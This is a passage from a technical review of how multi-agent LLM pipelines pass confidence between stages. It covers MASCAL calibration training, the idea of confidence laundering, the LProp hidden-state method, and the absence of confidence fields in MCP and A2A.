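and s̄ is the average of s over the response. Suppose the token that starts a new search has a probability of 60% when the model sees an upstream confidence of 30%, and 20% when the figure is hidden. Then s is 0.8. If the average is 0.1, this token gets a weight of 1.35, while a token that doesn't depend on the figure gets 0.95. If the final answer is right, training reinforces the decision to search more strongly than the surrounding text. If it is wrong, training discourages that decision more strongly. The extra calculation added 14% to the training time in the sequential version and isn't needed afterwards.

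### Where the gain comes from

The table shows results for the sequential version, averaged over three datasets. The Brier score is for the final answer.

| System | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One model, trained for correctness | 50.5% | 0.43 |
| One model, with calibration training | 53.0% | 0.21 |
| Pipeline, trained for correctness | 47.5% | 0.45 |
| Pipeline, with calibration training | 53.3% | 0.29 |
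| The same, with upstream confidence in the report | 55.5% | 0.22 |
| The same, with extra weighting (MASCAL) | 59.0% | 0.19 |

When the models passed no confidence, the pipeline was at best about as accurate as a single model with the same training. Passing a confidence figure added 2.2 points, and training the receiver to respond to it added another 3.6. These two gains, which depend on communication, make up about half of the 11.5-point gap between MASCAL and the pipeline trained only for correctness.

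The total gain also varied by dataset: 20 points on 2Wiki, 9 on HotpotQA and 6 on MuSiQue, the dataset that Fan and colleagues used for training. They also adapted the method from *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* to this pipeline, where it reached 49.8%, but that method was designed for models that all answer the same question.

### Hiding the figure or replacing it

Fan and colleagues changed only the upstream confidence figure at test time to check whether the trained receiver used it. They tested the sequential version, one in which two upstream models report on the same sub-question, and one in which the downstream model reviews a complete answer to a logic or math problem.

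| Upstream confidence | Sequential | Two reports | Logic review | Math review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| Marked unavailable | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| Random | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |

The receiver clearly used the confidence figure, and it searched more or revised the answer more often when upstream confidence was lower. Hiding the figure hurt the reviewer's performance little, perhaps because a reviewer can check the whole solution itself. A bad signal can be worse than none, since random figures hurt the reviewer's performance more than missing ones did.

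However, the nine-point drop in the sequential version overstates the value of passing the confidence figure. A pipeline that had calibration training but never passed a figure reached 53.3%, three points more than MASCAL with its figure hidden. A receiver that has learned to rely on the figure does worse without it than one that never had it. If an intermediate stage drops the figure, such a pipeline may therefore lose more than it gained from passing it.

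### A written number instead of a readout

When Fan and colleagues had the models write their confidence as a number instead of using the readout, accuracy in the sequential version fell from 59.0% to 50.0%. The receiver gets a number in both cases, so this comparison doesn't test hedges. The two methods differ in the quality of the number and in the training behind it, since the calibration loss can't be applied to written numbers. On MuSiQue, the upstream model's AUROC was 0.65 with written numbers and 0.87 with the readout. On logic problems, written numbers were no better than chance.

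In an earlier test with a single model, Fan and colleagues found that calibration training doesn't stop written confidence figures from clustering. On math problems, a model trained with RLCR had 15 usable confidence thresholds, compared with 372 for CREDO, their single-model system with the same kind of readout. Averaging over the digit probabilities instead of using the sampled number improved the AUROC of the models with written confidence but didn't close the calibration gap.

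Removing the calibration loss while keeping the readout also hurt MASCAL. In the version with two reports, accuracy fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of a trained pipeline that passed no confidence. In the other three settings, MASCAL without the loss still did better than that pipeline. The researchers conclude that an uncalibrated signal can mislead a receiver more than no signal. But they describe removing the loss only from the downstream model's training, so the reports it read probably still contained calibrated figures. The random figures in the review tasks are better evidence for their conclusion.

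### Longer chains and smaller models

Fan and colleagues also used the trained models, without further training, on MuSiQue questions that require three or four steps, with two or three handoffs.

| Steps and system | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, trained without confidence | 32.4% | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Three, MASCAL | 37.9% | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Four, trained without confidence | 17.2% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
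| Four, MASCAL | 20.2% | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The gain in accuracy shrinks to three points on the longest chains, and four out of five answers are still wrong. The confidence in the final answer holds up better, but the low Brier score partly reflects how rarely the answers are right. Stating 20% every time would score 0.16, slightly better than MASCAL's 0.17. The AUROC is more encouraging because it shows that the stated confidence still helps to pick out the right answers.

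The method also worked with smaller models. In the sequential version, it raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.8% with Qwen3-1.7B and from 41.1% to 51.2% with Qwen3-4B.

The final confidence can be used to choose which answers to recheck, though the benefit is small. Rerunning the sequential pipeline on the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, while rerunning it on a random 20% lowered accuracy by 0.2.

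### Mixed models and open-ended tasks

All of MASCAL's models come from one family, their roles are fixed, and every answer is either right or wrong. A downstream model trained on reports from a single sender may have learned patterns specific to that sender, so a developer who replaces the sender might have to retrain the downstream model. Fan and colleagues didn't test such a replacement.

Research on systems that combine different models has started with calibrating the group's confidence, which doesn't teach one model to act on another's. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) proposes a way to calibrate a group's confidence. It notes that earlier work mostly studied copies of one model, while real systems may combine models with different knowledge and confidence scales. It also notes that models that are wrong often give different wrong answers, so the leading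 answer's share of the vote understates the group's reliability.

For longer texts, Tan and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues that gives each sentence a confidence score and rewards the score according to whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. The judge must still mark every sentence right or wrong. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future research, and Fan and colleagues suggest training CREDO's readout on graded scores instead. A score of 0.7 would then mean an expected grade of 0.7, not a 70% chance of being right, and the receiver would have to know which was meant.

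Research on long tasks has a similar gap. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the closest earlier methods train a model's confidence in a single output, not in whether an agent will complete a task with many steps.

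## Is a single number enough to carry an earlier stage's doubt?

A single number can signal that a result needs checking, but not what is wrong with it or which other answers were close. Two papers from 2026 propose passing on part of the sending model's internal state as well. This worked better than a score in their experiments, but a short text summary did nearly as well, and it is unclear how much a good score would have missed.

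### How a near-tie becomes a clean result

Shi and colleagues argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (June 2026) that a pipeline can lose doubt even if no model rewrites a hedge. A stage's probabilities may be spread over several options, but the interface accepts only one tool call, search query or value in a data field. That output records the stage's decision but not how close it was.

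Their example has three possible search queries and two stages that choose among them.

| Query | Probability in a sure stage | Probability in an unsure stage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 36% |
| B | 3% | 34% |
| C | 2% | 30% |

Both stages send query A, so the search tool receives the same text from each. The entropy of the choice was 0.33 bits in the sure stage and 1.58 bits in the unsure one, almost the maximum for three options. Any check based only on the query must return the same result in both cases. A receiver that also has the user's question or the search results can estimate the risk itself, but it still can't determine how close the choice was.

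The format can also make a weak decision look sound. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a filled-in data field looks validated. Shi and colleagues call this *confidence laundering*, in which a fragile decision passes through an interface and comes out in a form that the next stage relies on too much.

### What a score leaves out

A single number would be enough to distinguish the two stages in the example, since 95% and 36% call for different treatment. But a score doesn't show why a result is doubtful or what would fix it.

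One example in the paper is the question of which country the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born in. The film has two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. Suppose a stage reports only that Zimmer wrote the music and was born in Germany, and adds "Confidence: 60%". The next stage could look up Zimmer's birthplace again, find Germany and become more confident. But the problem is that the question fits two people, and the remedy is to ask the user or give both answers.

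A low score can also result from a poor search, conflicting sources or the wrong choice of tool, and each needs a different response. Even the 36% is ambiguous, because it could belong to one of three nearly equal queries, in which case the pipeline could run all three, or to a clear favorite among dozens of unlikely ones.

Shi and colleagues accept that a score or a written explanation is enough when the risk is simple. For other cases they propose *latent uncertainty*, a signal taken from the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes internally before choosing each token. A developer could convert these states into a risk score, turn them into a few extra input vectors for the next model, or pass part of them on directly.

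### A test with one small model

To test the idea, the researchers had Qwen-1.5B answer HotpotQA questions with a web search tool. They sampled 20 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. A question counted as high-uncertainty if its answers were spread over many groups. They then checked whether a predictor could identify these questions from what the model passed on.

| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
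|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.62 | 70% |
| Answer and score | 0.67 | 77% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.79 | 79% |
| Answer and hidden states | 0.87 | 89% |

The accuracy figures look better than they are. Of the 600 questions the paper describes, 79% counted as high-uncertainty. If the test used the same labels, a predictor that always answered "high" would have matched the accuracy of the written description and beaten that of the score. AUROC doesn't have this problem and shows a clear advantage for hidden states.

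But the poor result reflects the quality of this particular score, so it doesn't show that one number is too little. The predictor had to recover a label that the researchers had derived from how widely the 20 answers were spread, which is itself a number. If the model had passed on that number, it would have predicted the label almost perfectly. A developer could compute a better score from the hidden states. Fan and colleagues' readout also gives the receiver only one number, but it separates right answers from wrong ones much better than a written percentage does.

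The label also measured how much the answers varied, not whether they were right. The predictor only had to detect uncertainty rather than finish a task, so the test can't show whether a downstream model would have made better decisions.

### LProp: passing on the alternatives

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026), a November follow-up from the same research group, tests whether hidden states help a later stage correct an answer. The paper argues that a score omits the alternatives the later stage needs when new evidence arrives. A full written account would include them, but every later stage would have to read it, and it would grow with each handoff.

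In LProp, the sending stage passes on a list of candidate answers. Each has a probability and a compressed piece of the hidden state, usually 64 numbers. When new evidence arrives, the language model encodes it, and a small trained network adjusts the probabilities. In its simplest form, the update is

new wᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(ρᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the probability of candidate i, and ρᵢ is the network's score for how well the evidence supports it, given that candidate's hidden-state numbers. Suppose the second model in the factory example passes on 70% for 1931, 25% for 1934 and 5% for any other year. Then a photograph from 1932 turns up, and it seems to show a building site. If ρ is −1 for 1931, +1 for 1934 and 0 for the rest, the new probabilities are 26%, 69% and 5%. A receiver given only "1931, 70%" could have lowered its confidence in 1931, but the photograph alone wouldn't have led it to 1934.

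In a real case from a statistics exam, the source gave 92% to the wrong option, D, and 5% to the right one, B. B rose to 77% after a worked solution arrived, and to 87% after a check of that solution. This case was chosen after the results were known, so it shows how the method works but not how often it succeeds.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B on four sets of questions. The source saw some of the evidence, and the receiver saw the rest in stages. The table compares LProp with AUQ on Qwen3-8B. In AUQ, an agent stores its stated confidence and an explanation, then reconsiders doubtful decisions. The score is accuracy, except on HotpotQA, where partly matching answers earn partial credit.

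| Questions | Score, AUQ | Score, LProp | AUROC, AUQ | AUROC, LProp | Tokens, AUQ | Tokens, LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 74.8% | 83.1% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 4,733 | 578 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 67.5% | 72.5% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 15,833 | 1,931 |
| MMLU math | 89.2% | 89.5% | 0.67 | 0.81 | 10,855 | 8,977 |
| HotpotQA | 51.3% | 52.5% | 0.59 | 0.75 | 13,919 | 8,260 |

LProp also had the best score and AUROC with Mistral, and it beat three other methods in all eight settings. With Mistral, AUQ's AUROC was below 0.5 on three of the four sets, so adding an explanation doesn't correct a misleading confidence figure.

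These comparisons favor LProp because its network trained on 512 to 4,096 questions with known answers for each set, while the other methods trained only where their original design required it. AUQ's high token count also includes the tokens spent reconsidering, so it is a poor measure of how many tokens it takes to pass on one sentence of explanation.

### How much the hidden states added

Another experiment is more informative because it kept Qwen3-8B and the evidence the same and changed what the source passed on. The table shows the share of correct answers.

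| What the source passed on | BoolQ | StrategyQA | MMLU math | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's own answer, before new evidence | 70.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 47.9% |
| Probabilities | 78.1% | 66.7% | 89.8% | 47.3% |
| Text summary of up to 128 tokens | 82.5% | 73.3% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
| Probabilities and hidden states | 84.0% | 75.2% | 91.4% | 51.4% |

On yes-or-no questions, a list of probabilities amounts to a single number, because the chance of "yes" fixes the chance of "no". So the first two columns test whether one number is enough, and there the hidden states added six to nine points. But part of that gap comes from the receiver's design, since a different network of about the same size, also given only the probabilities, reached 81.9% on BoolQ and 69.6% on StrategyQA.

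The extra information may also have been evidence rather than doubt. The receiver never saw the source's part of the evidence, and hidden states computed from a passage contain some of its content. The text summary also described that evidence, and it came within two points of the hidden states on every set. Hidden states might therefore add less in an ordinary pipeline, where the sender already passes on supporting sentences.

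LProp can recover only answers that the source listed. On HotpotQA, where the source built its list from four sampled answers, the receiver corrected 21 of 267 wrong answers.

The paper also supports the case for a better score. In a separate test, a single estimate of the risk that an answer was wrong combined hidden states with other signals, such as token probabilities. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.81 with Qwen3-8B and 0.90 with Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.75 and 0.83 for semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning. A pipeline could use this better estimate and still pass on one number.

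### Access, compatibility and oversight

Hidden states are impractical for many pipelines. Developers can't read them from the many commercial models whose interfaces return only text or token probabilities. Hidden states also depend on the model that produced them. Shi and colleagues used the same model as source and receiver in each setting, and they note that a developer who changes the model may have to refit the trained parts. A number or a sentence still works with a receiver from another company, even if the new model interprets it somewhat differently.

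Organizations may not want their agents to share internal states with other organizations' agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a standard for communication between agents, includes the principle of "opaque execution", under which agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts or plans.

People also can't read hidden states. If the factory report gives the wrong year, an investigator can see that the second model wrote "70%, a company brochure gives 1934" and that the third model ignored it. The investigator couldn't learn this from a list of 64 numbers. The June paper therefore recommends pairing hidden states with a readable summary wherever people have to inspect the system, though this loses some of the savings from using hidden states.

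### Comparing the options

The table compares four ways to pass on doubt about the factory's opening date.

| Form | Example | Cost | Can a person audit it? | Use by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 70% | A few tokens | Yes, by comparing figures with outcomes | Simple thresholds |
| Number with a reason | 70%, a company brochure gives 1934 | About a sentence, which the receiver must read | Yes, and the reason suggests what to check | Thresholds for the number; a model has to interpret the reason |
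| Alternatives with probabilities | 1931: 70%, 1934: 25%, other: 5% | One line, plus any extra sampling | Yes, but the cause of the doubt may be missing | Thresholds, comparison of the top two, updates with new evidence |
| Hidden states | 64 numbers for each date | Little or no text, but training, storage and access to the model | No | Only through a component trained for that model |

A list of alternatives with probabilities is probably the best thing to pass on when the possible answers are short and distinct, as with dates or search queries. It includes the single number, and when two answers are nearly tied, software can run both queries or look for evidence that distinguishes the two dates. A list is less useful for a long report, where the alternatives may differ in many details. It also wouldn't necessarily help with the film composers, because a stage that had missed the ambiguity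 might list Germany at 95%.

A reason for doubt is most useful when it leads to a particular action. A developer could define a short list of codes, such as "sources conflict", "question unclear" and "too little evidence", and have software respond differently to each. This would follow the June paper's advice to link each kind of uncertainty to a remedy, though neither paper tested this with written reasons. The developer would also need to check the codes the model chooses, since a model can give a plausible reason that has little to do with why its answer is unreliable.

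### Confidence fields in agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, leaves it to developers to convey any doubt about a result. In its draft schema, a tool result has fields for text and other content, for structured data and for whether the call ended in an error, but none for confidence. A search that runs normally but returns a doubtful date would count as a success.

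MCP content can also carry a "priority" between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability but measures the content's importance. A developer who used it for confidence would be telling other software to treat doubtful results as unimportant. MCP may add new fields, but the five open proposals for annotations listed in a March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) have titles about trust, sensitivity, secrets, unsafe output and governance, not confidence.

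A2A, whose first full version was frozen in March 2026, is similar. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents the formats for messages, their parts and a task's finished outputs. None of the three has a confidence field, though all accept free-form metadata.

Both protocols can still carry confidence if a developer defines a place for it. An MCP tool can declare an output schema with fields for an answer, a probability, alternatives and a reason, and its structured results must follow that schema. In A2A, the same fields could go into a structured message part or the metadata. But without a shared definition, another developer whose system receives "confidence: 0.7" can't know what the number refers to or whether anyone has checked it against outcomes.

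Many existing tools also don't use the structured option. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of code from 22 popular MCP servers, found that 18 returned their results only as text. Eight of these sent structured data as a string that software could parse, while the other ten turned it into prose or another readable format. With those ten, a confidence figure would reach the next model as part of the text, and a later summary could drop it.
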